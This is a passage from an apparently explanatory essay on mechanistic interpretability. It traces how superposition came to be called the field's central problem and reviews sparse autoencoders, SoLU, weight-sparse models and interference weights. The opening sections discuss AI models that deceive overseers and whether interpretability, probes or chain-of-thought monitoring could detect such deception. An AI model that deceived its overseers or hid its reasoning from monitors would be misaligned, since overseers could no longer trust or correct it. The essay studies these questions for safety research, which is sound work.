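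Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models are different because they do a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. Giving each task its own variables would take far more dimensions than a layer has, so the model reuses dimensions for different tasks. Autoencoders are designed to find this kind of sparsity. An autoencoder also has a limited number of directions to cover all the tasks, so it may do better to use 50 for the animals' properties than 1,000 for individual animals.

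Sam Marks and two collaborators had run an experiment that partly addresses Bushnaq's worry. They trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest Pythia model, then on the same model with random weights. The features from the random model looked much worse. Most had no obvious pattern, and the best responded to particular tokens. The features from the trained model therefore reflected something it had learned, not just patterns in the text. This is only a partial answer because a model can learn enough to separate giraffes from elephants without using either as a variable in its later calculations.

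One way to test whether a method misses deception would be to build deceptive models and try the method on them. Shlegeris did not see how to make this test fair. If the people building the models could use only a few simple techniques, the deception might be easier to find than deception that arose naturally. If they could use any technique, they could design models to defeat the method, which might then fail the test even though it would have worked on a real case.

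By May 2025, Nanda considered it extremely hard to prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, since researchers could always have missed one. In reply, a commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. They would leave out the other 0.1%, along with any deception it contained, without needing to know what was in it.

A participant in the 2023 dialogue agreed with the idea in principle, but said that existing explanations covered only about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they addressed. Nanda added that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction might preserve more information than researchers realised, for example in the exact values of its activations. Many simple rules that each made sense might also do something unexpected together, which was Greenblatt's worry about interactions. Nanda mainly doubted whether anyone could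 reach 99.9% at all.

### Is a guarantee necessary?

Finding deception is easier than ruling it out, because one clear example is enough. Greenblatt thought that interpretability, if successful, could help researchers construct inputs that lead a deceptive model to reveal itself. Habryka suggested watching for obvious warning signs, such as neurons associated with murder and deception activating when someone asks an innocent question. This would miss many kinds of deception, but a positive result would still be informative.

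Neither use requires a full list of features, but it isn't clear that either requires mechanistic interpretability. Shlegeris thought simpler approaches, such as asking the model questions, were reasonably likely to uncover the same evidence. Another participant proposed training a probe to recognise deception without first dividing the activations into features.

Charbel-Raphaël took a similar view of most proposed uses of interpretability and expected other methods to do better. He preferred to monitor AI systems of roughly human ability by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also wanted developers to favour designs that keep this reasoning in understandable English.

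In the later review, Charbel-Raphaël conceded that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that he might have been wrong about whether researchers could list a model's features. But he saw no clear way to turn such a list into an argument that the model was safe. The first major audits of deception had come from prompting models and studying their behaviour. Finding a feature for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, did not amount to an audit, since a model might use the feature only to recognise flattery in others.

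Some researchers who disagreed with Charbel-Raphaël defended interpretability without claiming that it could guarantee safety. Replying to his post, Richard Ngo argued that it is unreasonable to demand a detailed account of how basic research will be useful, since Galileo could not have given one for astronomy. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for understanding how deep learning works.

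In another reply, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said he hoped interpretability would provide new tools for other safety methods. For example, when two AI systems debate a question to help a person judge the answer, each might be able to challenge what the other was thinking as well as what it said. Abram Demski agreed that the version of enumerative safety in the post was a bad idea, but was still considering interpretability work as a way to find and redirect a model's goals. These replies answer the charge that interpretability has no good use, but mostly don't address the objections to enumerative safety.

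Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning was that a deceptive AI system can easily say the right things but would have much more trouble faking its internal processes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for interpretability in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), although Nanda later noted that Amodei did not call it the only option.

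In the May 2025 post, Nanda argued that people who reasoned this way held behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Superposition and errors in existing tools also prevent confident conclusions about a model's internal processes. Nanda suggested that a highly reliable safeguard might be one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda did not expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to produce such a safeguard for AI systems far more intelligent than people.

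Nanda still thought interpretability worth funding as one of several imperfect defences. Its errors differ from those of behavioural tests, so a deceptive model that passes one kind of check may fail the other. It could also help with less advanced systems that are dangerous but easier to control. Neither use requires a complete list of a model's features, but without one, interpretability can't support the claim that a model will "never" deceive anyone. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that neither interpretability nor any other method would provide that guarantee. That December, Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models and would prioritise work it could test on existing ones.

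## How did superposition come to be called the central problem?

Anthropic's researchers gradually came to call superposition the main obstacle to interpretability. Their wording grew stronger from 2020 to early 2023, when Chris Olah put it most strongly in a talk to other researchers. That October, Anthropic announced that the next main obstacle was engineering.

### From car detectors to a "clear challenge"

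In *Zoom In*, their 2020 article on InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda", their plan to explain networks through features and the connections between them. Superposition had a smaller part in the article, where they listed it as one of three recurring patterns. Another was detecting left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then combining them.

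Polysemantic neurons were also just one of several difficulties. Researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features. If networks do not, researchers might have to study each important model from scratch. Findings about small circuits also left most of a network's behaviour unexplained.

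The problem became more pressing with language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that he and Olah turned to these models when they started Anthropic, and quickly found that the vast majority of neurons mixed many unrelated words and concepts.

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues called superposition "a clear challenge to the most promising path we see" for showing that a network won't do certain harmful things. The claim concerned only that path, which was to list every feature, but the problem being named had shifted from polysemantic neurons to their supposed cause. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, neurons can respond to several features for other reasons, so calling superposition the problem also means accepting an explanation for polysemanticity. In 2022, the clearest evidence for that explanation came from toy models.

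Newcomers soon heard about the paper. Around autumn 2022, Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* put it in the top group of three, under the heading "What is Mechanistic Interpretability?". Nanda told readers to study the section on safety strategy closely and skim most of the rest, including the geometry. Nanda called the geometry "a bit of a nerd snipe" (a puzzle that distracts clever people) and said it might not apply to real models.

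At the start of 2023, Nanda published the list *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its section on superposition describes "one of the key challenges" as breaking a network's activations into parts that researchers can understand separately. Superposition matters because it rules out the easiest way of doing this, which is to study one neuron at a time. Nanda was most interested in how networks compute more features than they have neurons, which seemed both more important and more confusing than how they store them. But superposition was still one of several topics on the list, which had separate sections on small language models, circuits in real models, algorithmic tasks and changes during training.

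### Olah's talk in February 2023

The strongest statement of superposition's importance is in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), a talk posted by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and dated 26 February 2023. Olah said that superposition increasingly seemed to be the question on which the field's impact on safety would "rise or fall". Some of the audience knew little about the field, and he expected some to doubt its value.

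Olah gave two main reasons. Without understanding superposition, researchers could not know what a model's weights were doing. They also could not rule out a feature that activates very rarely and makes the model behave in a completely different way. As an example of how rare a feature might be, Olah wondered whether his own name came up once in every hundred million tokens. A researcher who searches ten million tokens has about a 90% chance of never seeing a feature that rare.

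He also explained why he expected more superposition in language models than in image models. A model can ignore most features if a few provide most of the improvement in performance, but many more are worth storing if the benefit declines slowly from the most useful feature to the least. Olah thought that the decline is slow for language models because there is so much for them to learn. Their features are also rarer. A single photograph may contain dozens of vertical edges, but most texts never mention a given person.

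Olah named superposition and scalability as two major challenges for the plan to rule out harmful behaviour by listing features. Scalability was a challenge because researchers had explained only tiny circuits, while the models were enormous. He was "very worried" about superposition but more optimistic about scalability, because AI systems might do much of the analysis or researchers might find patterns that simplified it. However, either approach was hard to start while superposition mixed together the features researchers wanted to analyse.

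One of Olah's examples shows why he put superposition first. Some image networks split their layers into parallel branches, and similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch. In InceptionV1, one branch is full of neurons that compare colours and another is full of curve detectors. Olah said that researchers could find similar groups in networks without branches by looking at which features were most strongly connected. Such groups would make a large model easier to understand, much as departments do for a large company. But they were harder to see in the later layers of image models, and Olah did not see them at all in language models. He guessed that superposition was hiding them by overlaying unrelated computations. If he was right, solving superposition would also help with scalability, but nobody could check this without first separating the features.

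In the same talk, Olah acknowledged that researchers could do other valuable work in mechanistic interpretability without solving superposition, though they would "surrender a great deal". He described the plan to rule out harmful behaviour as "very ambitious and wild and kind of crazy", and said nobody was close to achieving it. He also called the evidence for superposition in large models "suggestive", whereas in the toy models researchers could show exactly what happened.

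Olah was also trying to recruit people. He told the audience that superposition might be worth their time because it was important, had "very rich mathematical structure", and was open to researchers without much computing power. Recruiting gave him a reason to stress the problem's importance, but he had also chosen to work on it himself, and three months later he wrote that his team was focused on it.

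### Statements from March to October 2023

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published on 8 March 2023, ten days after Olah's talk, gives superposition much less attention. The company called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" and listed it first among six areas of safety research. It explained that the work would be difficult because language models are large and complex programs, and added in brackets that superposition "only makes things harder". The company wasn't telling the public that the field's impact depended on superposition, but it may not have disagreed with Olah, since a statement about a company's whole approach to safety has less room for technical detail than a talk to researchers.

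Nanda's wording was closer to Olah's by then. In *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a talk to an effective altruism audience, Nanda (2023) called understanding superposition in language models "one of the most important open problems in the field". The talk came about three weeks after *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the study of neurons that respond to compound words. Before that study, Nanda said, "we just didn't really have empirical evidence of superposition in models", and called this embarrassing. Olah had therefore made his strongest statement before researchers had good evidence of superposition in language models, when the case rested on the toy models, the mathematics and the many neurons nobody could interpret.

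In *Interpretability Dreams*, published on 24 May 2023, Olah explained what his team hoped to do if it could solve superposition. He acknowledged that the team's focus on "the challenge of superposition" had often left its plans for other problems, especially scalability, unclear. He wrote that there might be a path to claims such as "a model will never lie" if researchers could solve "both superposition and scalability".

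Solving superposition could make the scale of the task more obvious. Large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features, so separating the features would give researchers a longer list to understand. Olah hoped that many features would belong to families. For example, Anthropic had found neurons that each seemed to respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such features for 50 tokens in 10 languages, researchers could describe all 500 with one table instead of studying each separately. Olah compared this to a large database, which people can understand because it has a structure.

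Another way to handle a long list of features is to have AI systems explain them. Olah thought this might be necessary, but that the existing methods he knew of would still require solving superposition. He also worried about relying on one AI system to check another, because interpretability might then fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers reported that they had split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features that were much easier to interpret than the neurons. In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the company wrote that "for the first time" it felt the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". Olah made the same claim on social media. He also raised two questions about scale: whether the method would work on large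 models, and whether a detailed picture of their parts could answer the questions people cared about.

Anthropic's announcement never uses the word "superposition". It says the old obstacle was that individual neurons were uninterpretable, which is close to how Olah and colleagues had described it in 2020. This wording may just be plainer language for a general audience, but it makes the claim of success easier to support. Finding thousands of clear features shows that there are better things to study than neurons, but solving superposition in the 2022 paper's sense would require finding all the features. Anthropic also said only that the method had the "potential" to get past the obstacle, and that it still had to work on models many times larger.

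In eight months, the main worry had shifted from superposition to scale, which Olah had been more optimistic about in February. This shift was based on results from a small model. Nanda also added a note to the superposition problems, saying that work with sparse autoencoders "substantially changes the landscape" of which ones mattered.

### Why did the description spread?

The move to language models is the best-supported explanation for why Anthropic's own researchers became so concerned. Olah and Amodei both describe it, and it fits the team's finding that people could quickly interpret only about a third of the neurons in standard language models. It explains why uninterpretable neurons became a bigger problem, but not why researchers blamed superposition for them.

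The toy models probably helped with that, because they turned a vague complaint about neurons into a precise question. A researcher could vary the sparsity of the features and see exactly how the network stored them. Olah mentioned the mathematics as an attraction, which is some direct evidence for this explanation. But the question was much less precise for real models. Olah admitted in the February talk that he had no compelling definition of a feature, and Nanda, who wanted "crisp conceptual frameworks", was still "pretty confused about what is even going on with superposition".

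The experiments needed little compute, which made it easier for people to join in. Elhage and colleagues shared a notebook of code that reproduced some of their results, and Nanda recommended the paper as a first project because the models were tiny and quick to train. Nanda's list had about 40 numbered problems on superposition, graded by difficulty. The easy ones included repeating the experiments with features that are either fully on or off, and the hard ones included finding a real model that handles two features sharing a direction when both are present. A volunteer took on one of these problems on the sign-up sheet, *Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, in May 2023, replacing the toy model's ReLU with a GeLU. Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood had published a similar comparison seven months earlier.

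Superposition took few resources to study, but so did other topics, so that can't explain why people thought it especially important. Nanda also recommended that people new to interpretability research train small networks on algorithmic tasks, such as a form of addition. Nanda warned that toy models were harder than they looked, because the difficult part was choosing one that captured the real problem. Nanda's first attempt put the ReLU on the small layer, where it did nothing useful, so the results looked interesting but meant little.

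The replications by researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI probably made the paper more credible. They also showed that people at rival companies thought it worth checking. But someone can reproduce a pentagon of features without believing that superposition is the field's main problem, so the replications are weak evidence that the researchers agreed with Olah that it was.

The evidence for the influence of one organisation, Anthropic, is stronger. The strongest statements came from Olah. Nanda, who did much to introduce newcomers to the topic, had worked with Olah at Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind's interpretability team when the podcast AXRP (2023) released their interview in early February. Anthropic's ideas were therefore spreading partly through people who changed jobs. In a reading list, Nanda recommended everything Olah had written and called him "far and away the best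 interpretability researcher in the world", while admitting to some bias. Casper complained that the new vocabulary had cut safety researchers off from older work on entanglement, which also suggests that a small group strongly influenced how others described the problem.

Despite Anthropic's influence, other researchers may also have had their own reasons to work on superposition. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites work on sparse autoencoders by Sharkey and colleagues from 2022, before Olah's talk. Amodei also writes that Anthropic found the method "in parallel with others". These researchers had already decided that superposition was worth working on, though they may have taken the idea from the Anthropic paper.

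Courses and introductory articles mostly show that the idea lasted, not how it began. An explainer, *What are polysemantic neurons*, repeats the "major challenge" wording from 2020 almost exactly. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* calls superposition "a generalized problem for interpretability", because features in superposition can't be found by studying neurons one at a time. A student's notes from a July 2024 course, *Axiom Futures AI Safety Week 6*, list superposition as a topic but define it as a single neuron holding several features. That is a definition of polysemanticity, the problem superposition was proposed to explain. The distinction had partly disappeared by the time the idea reached this student, but one student's notes can't show how common this was.

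### Other candidates for the main problem

Calling superposition the central problem can mean that it is the hardest problem in interpretability, or that researchers have to solve it before the others. Olah suggested both in February 2023. The second claim is more useful for deciding what to work on, and it seems to be true of some problems but not others.

Scalability is the main other candidate for interpretability's central problem. Olah's argument that superposition comes first is convincing for plans that depend on a full list of features, since researchers can't organise or automatically explain features they haven't found. But Nanda's 2023 talk described progress on larger models made without such a list. Researchers had asked how GPT-2 Small finishes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". They replaced the activations of one component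 at a time with its activations on a different sentence, and identified about 25 attention heads that were mostly responsible for the answer. Another group had partly automated this kind of search. These methods show which parts of a model matter for a task, but not necessarily every feature those parts represent, so they fit Olah's exception for useful work that leaves superposition unsolved.

The same study showed that it is also hard to check whether an explanation is correct. When the researchers switched off an important head, later heads changed their behaviour to compensate, so the first head looked less important than it was. Nanda thought interpretability researchers could very easily fool themselves with "beautiful" explanations that turn out to be wrong. A list of features would not solve this problem, because a model could still compensate when someone removed a feature.

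In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a lack of agreement on what to study and how to judge results. That lack of agreement, which includes the dispute over how to define a feature, is a more basic candidate for the central problem.

### How later accounts describe the episode

Reviews of the field have given superposition a prominent place without calling it the main problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* presents it as the first of its formal hypotheses and devotes a boxed section to the toy model. Its abstract, however, lists the challenges as "scalability, automation, and comprehensive interpretation". Superposition is relevant to all three, especially the last, but the review treats it mainly as an idea about how networks represent things.

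The abstract of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a broader view, dividing the open problems into three groups: improving the field's methods, working out how to apply them to particular goals, and dealing with the social and technical questions that the work raises. Separating features would belong to the first group. Someone could separate every feature and still not know how to use the result to make a model safer. Critics had found the same gap in the plan to list every feature.

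Anthropic continued to describe superposition as an obstacle that it was overcoming. Its undated *Interpretability info sheet* has the heading "Overcoming the Challenge of Superposition" and then refers to "one key obstacle". *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) still emphasized engineering after Anthropic had applied its method to Claude 3 Sonnet, though the company's researchers also stressed that the science and the engineering depended closely on each other.

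Amodei writes in his 2025 essay that the difficulty of interpreting superposition "blocked progress for a while", until sparse autoencoders revealed clearer concepts. He warns that his view reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also uses "superposition" for the observation that most neurons mix many concepts, which blurs the same distinction as the student's notes do.

The figures in Amodei's essay suggest that the breakthrough was only partial. He reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If Sonnet has a billion, the company had found about 3% of them. That was enough to restart progress, as Amodei says, but Elhage and colleagues had called superposition a challenge to safety because it made a full list of features hard to get, and Anthropic was still far from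 having one.

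## Have the proposed ways out of superposition worked?

"Toy Models of Superposition" proposed three ways to get a full list of a model's features: train the model without superposition, find the feature directions after training, or combine the two. Elhage and colleagues thought any of these could work if the model didn't have to be competitive, but all three looked very difficult for a modern language model. Four years later, researchers have learned a lot from each approach, but nobody has a full list of features for a competitive model.

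The phase diagrams gave Elhage and colleagues one reason to hope that superposition could be eliminated. If it faded gradually as conditions changed, researchers might keep reducing it without ever getting rid of it. A sharp border suggests that a model pushed across it would have no superposition at all. Later work weakened this argument, mainly because the region without superposition may not exist under realistic conditions. It disappeared in the 2026 study of 10,000 sparse features that were all equally important. Gradual transitions are a smaller problem. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues studied at Redwood, features often move out of superposition gradually, but one that is important enough still gets a full dimension.

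### Training models without superposition

Superposition is easy to remove from the toy models. Elhage and colleagues did it by adding a penalty to the loss, λ‖h‖₁, which is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden layer's activations. A feature of strength 1 that lies along one neuron's axis adds λ to the loss. If its direction is halfway between two axes, both activations are 0.71 and it adds 1.41λ. The penalty therefore pushes features onto the axes and removes those that reduce the original loss by less than the penalty they add. The network then does worse on its original task because it stores fewer features.

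A language model might lose much more without superposition. "Toy Models of Superposition" guessed that its authors came up less than once in every million tokens, yet language models knew about several of them. If a model knows about a huge number of things that rare, superposition may be making it work like a much bigger model.

However, models are limited mainly by computation rather than by the number of neurons, and a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each input to only a few of its parts, can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Suppose a neuron responds to three unrelated features, each present 1% of the time, so that it is active about 3% of the time. Three separate neurons would each be active 1% of the time, so if only active neurons used computation, giving each feature its own neuron would take no more computation. Real models can't save computation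 this precisely, because they have to switch neurons on and off in blocks. Elhage and colleagues offered this only as an example of why a competitive model without superposition might be possible.

Anthropic had already tried a different change to the architecture. *Softmax Linear Units*, from June 2022, replaced the usual activation function in a language model's MLP layers with one called SoLU:

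SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Each activation is then multiplied by its share. If a feature activates one neuron at 4 and three others at 0, the first neuron's activation only drops to about 3.8. If the feature instead activates all four neurons at 2, each gets a share of a quarter and drops to 0.5. The two patterns had the same length before this step, but the second is now about a quarter as long as the first. This encourages the model to put features on single neurons.

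In blinded tests, Elhage and colleagues could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in standard ones, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, recovered the lost performance. They came to suspect that this worked partly by letting superposition back in, since rescaling can bring back the spread-out patterns that SoLU had shrunk. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to read and others harder. The researchers still considered it a net gain, which is reasonable if the goal is to understand more neurons, but SoLU is less helpful for making sure that no feature is missing.

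The loss of performance was also evidence for superposition, because removing polysemantic neurons should have had little effect if they were just an accident of training. The researchers called their results "moderate evidence" for the superposition hypothesis.

Five months later, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found a case where removing polysemantic neurons did not hurt a network's performance. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, they generated inputs with 512 features, about eight of which were present at a time. They compressed these to 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix, then trained a network to recover the original features. In the main experiments the network had 1,024 neurons, twice as many as it needed to give each feature its own.

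Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss in very different ways. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and four had neurons that were mostly monosemantic. When a feature had two neurons, they worked together to distinguish the feature from interference rather than duplicating each other.

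The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried lowering every network's initial biases by 1. At first no neuron fired and the network could not learn, but weight decay on the biases slowly raised them until neurons began to fire and learning started. The researchers turned the weight decay off for the second half of training so that it would not affect the final solution. This method reliably produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. When the task was to compute absolute values, the method also needed a high learning rate or less weight decay, but the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss on that task.

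These results show that polysemantic neurons can be an accident of training, as Lecomte and colleagues later argued, but not that a language model could do without such neurons, since the most monosemantic networks had more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute needed for the extra neurons by making the network sparse, but its performance fell substantially. Even their most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to most of the features and mainly adjusted how confident the network was in its output.

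### Removing the weights instead

OpenAI researchers went further by restricting the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest values in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, which makes it hard for a neuron to share a concept with many others.

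They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Fixing the parts in a circuit instead, and leaving the rest of the model alone, severely damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on them.

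The whole quotation mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure they had not yet seen is good evidence that they had understood the circuit.

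*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a July 2026 follow-up, found that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually. This was not true of weights in an ordinary model from the Pythia family.

Gao and colleagues described their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. For a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits clearer but the model worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They studied three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Some neurons, but not all, had only one meaning across all the training text.

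In the same study, Gao and colleagues also tried a version of the third approach, which combines the other two. Elhage and colleagues had argued that reducing superposition slightly should barely affect the loss, because training stops where small changes in superposition no longer matter to it, and that the resulting model might be easier to decode. Gao and colleagues instead left the ordinary model unchanged and trained a weight-sparse model to imitate it. They connected the two at every layer with "bridges", small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's. A researcher can then study a computation in the sparse model and check its effect in the ordinary one. The results were preliminary, and the approach depends on how faithfully the sparse model copies the original.

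### Finding the directions afterwards

Most researchers chose to study ordinary models, since this avoids any loss of performance. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations a from the model and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(a − c) + b)

â = W_d f + c

The list f has one entry for each learned feature, usually many more than a has dimensions. Each column of W_d is a feature's direction, with length one, and c is a constant starting point. The output â is an attempt to rebuild a by adding up the directions of the active features. Training minimises

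L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first part of this loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few.

In the earlier triangle example, A alone at 0.8 and the mixture of all three features both rebuild the activations perfectly. But the penalty is 0.8λ for A alone and 1.1λ for the mixture, so training pushes toward the simpler explanation.

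The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of features. For a single feature with a true strength of x, the loss is lowest when f = x − λ/2. Later designs reduced this shrinkage, for example by allowing a fixed number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested sparse autoencoders in December 2022, three months after "Toy Models of Superposition" came out. Their autoencoders recovered the known features of artificial data, but the results were inconclusive on a small language model, where the true features weren't known.

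In 2023, two groups evaluated the features themselves and reported more success. Cunningham and colleagues applied autoencoders to small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted the feature's activations. The learned features scored better than neurons, random directions and directions from standard statistical methods.

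Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and about 131,000 features on that layer's activations. A researcher then rated how clear the neurons and the learned features were on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher could not even suggest what it responded to, while the median feature scored 12. When the output of the autoencoder with about 4,000 features replaced the layer's real activations, it preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. This work led Anthropic to announce in October 2023 that the next obstacle was engineering.

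By May 2024, Anthropic had applied the method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The three autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Many of the features were abstract, and some responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. When the researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affected the model's behaviour in the way its label suggested.

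The list was far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. About 65% of that autoencoder's features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million features that did. A few of the inactive ones may have been very rare, like the feature Olah had imagined for his own name, but most had probably never come to represent anything.

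### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

Scores like 79% can make an autoencoder look better than it is, partly because a model's loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. Raising the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, but a linear score treats the two as equal. Lucius Bushnaq argued in a 2024 comment that researchers should instead measure how much training the autoencoder's error undoes. By that measure, putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model reduced it to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit would require autoencoders at several layers at once, which could degrade the model further.

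Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, basically agreed with Bushnaq. Nanda did too, but pointed out that converting a loss into an amount of computation is difficult. He still guessed that autoencoders could be useful.

Making the autoencoder larger fills in missing features but also divides existing ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. A larger one had three, including one that mostly responded to digits. Each version is reasonable, but there is no obvious size at which an autoencoder has found all the features. This matters for the original safety plan, which assumed that a model has a definite number of features to check.

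Feature absorption is worse, because it makes a feature unreliable. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to detect words starting with a given letter but missed some of them for no apparent reason. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" might not respond to "short".

The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a model represents "starts with s" and "the word short" as two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1 when "short" appears. An autoencoder that activates a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. If it instead learns a single direction halfway between them, it can rebuild the same activations with one feature of strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. It still needs the general "starts with s" feature for other words, but that feature no longer activates on "short". Someone who labelled it "starts with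 s" after reading many examples would be right almost every time but would have no warning about the exceptions. A feature for deception with similar gaps could miss the cases that mattered.

In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported testing autoencoders on a practical safety task, detecting requests with harmful intent, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A simple probe trained directly on the model's activations was almost perfect. Single autoencoder features did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. This was disappointing because supporters had hoped that clean features would help most in new situations.

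The team therefore gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. But a detection task favours probes, since researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. Autoencoders may be more useful for discovering things nobody thought to label, and the team still saw a use for them in exploring models. That December, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues set out the team's wider turn away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

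### From activations to weights

Even if these problems were solved and researchers had a perfect list of features, they would still need to know how the features in one layer affect those in the next. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argued that superposition obscures these effects too. If two layers store features in overlapping directions, the weights between them overlap as well, so some apparent connections between features are only side effects of superposition. The paper called these connections interference weights.

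The original toy model already contains connections between features that do nothing useful. Its task is to return each feature unchanged, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. In the pentagon, WᵀW has five such connections and another 20 between different features, with values of about 0.31 or −0.81. A researcher who knew the five features perfectly but not the network's purpose could easily conclude that the features influence one another.

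A network with 100 features in 20 dimensions has 100 real connections and up to 9,900 false ones, called interference weights. Olah and colleagues trained two such networks from different random starting points. The real connections were strongly positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in 2023 when comparing two language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

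In this example, the real connections are large and most of the false ones are small, so one could discard any connection below a certain size. The researchers then gave a network with 128 features and 16 dimensions a more complicated calculation, and the real and false connections overlapped in size. They also overlapped for the base64 feature in the language model. Discarding small connections would therefore remove some real ones and keep some false ones.

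A more reliable test is to remove each connection and see whether the loss rises. But the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic was already using tens of millions of features and feared it might eventually need billions. With 30 million features in each of two layers, there are 900 trillion possible connections between them. Olah and colleagues also tried signs of a real connection that take less computation to check, such as how large an effect it has on average or how often it has any effect. These looked promising for keeping the connections that matter most to the loss, rather than for finding every real one.

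Anthropic's researchers had partly avoided the problem by studying attribution graphs, which show how a model reached its answer to one particular input. These graphs include only the features active on that input, which leaves out most false connections. But a safety claim about everything a model might do needs a description that covers all inputs, and Olah and colleagues thought interference weights might be the "fundamental bottleneck" to getting one. Elhage and colleagues had hoped to show that features for deception take no part in certain circuits, but interference weights would make those features appear to take part in almost everything.

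It may be possible to ignore the false connections, since the model gains nothing from them and a deliberate plan would presumably use real ones. Olah and colleagues thought this was likely but said it needed serious scrutiny, and attackers may be able to exploit interference through adversarial examples, which is one reason for doubt. Olah and colleagues called the note preliminary and told readers to treat all its claims with low confidence. However, its basic point doesn't depend on the experiments. Finding every feature would have met the 2022 definition of solving superposition but would not have been enough to understand how the model works.

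### Were the neurons readable after all?

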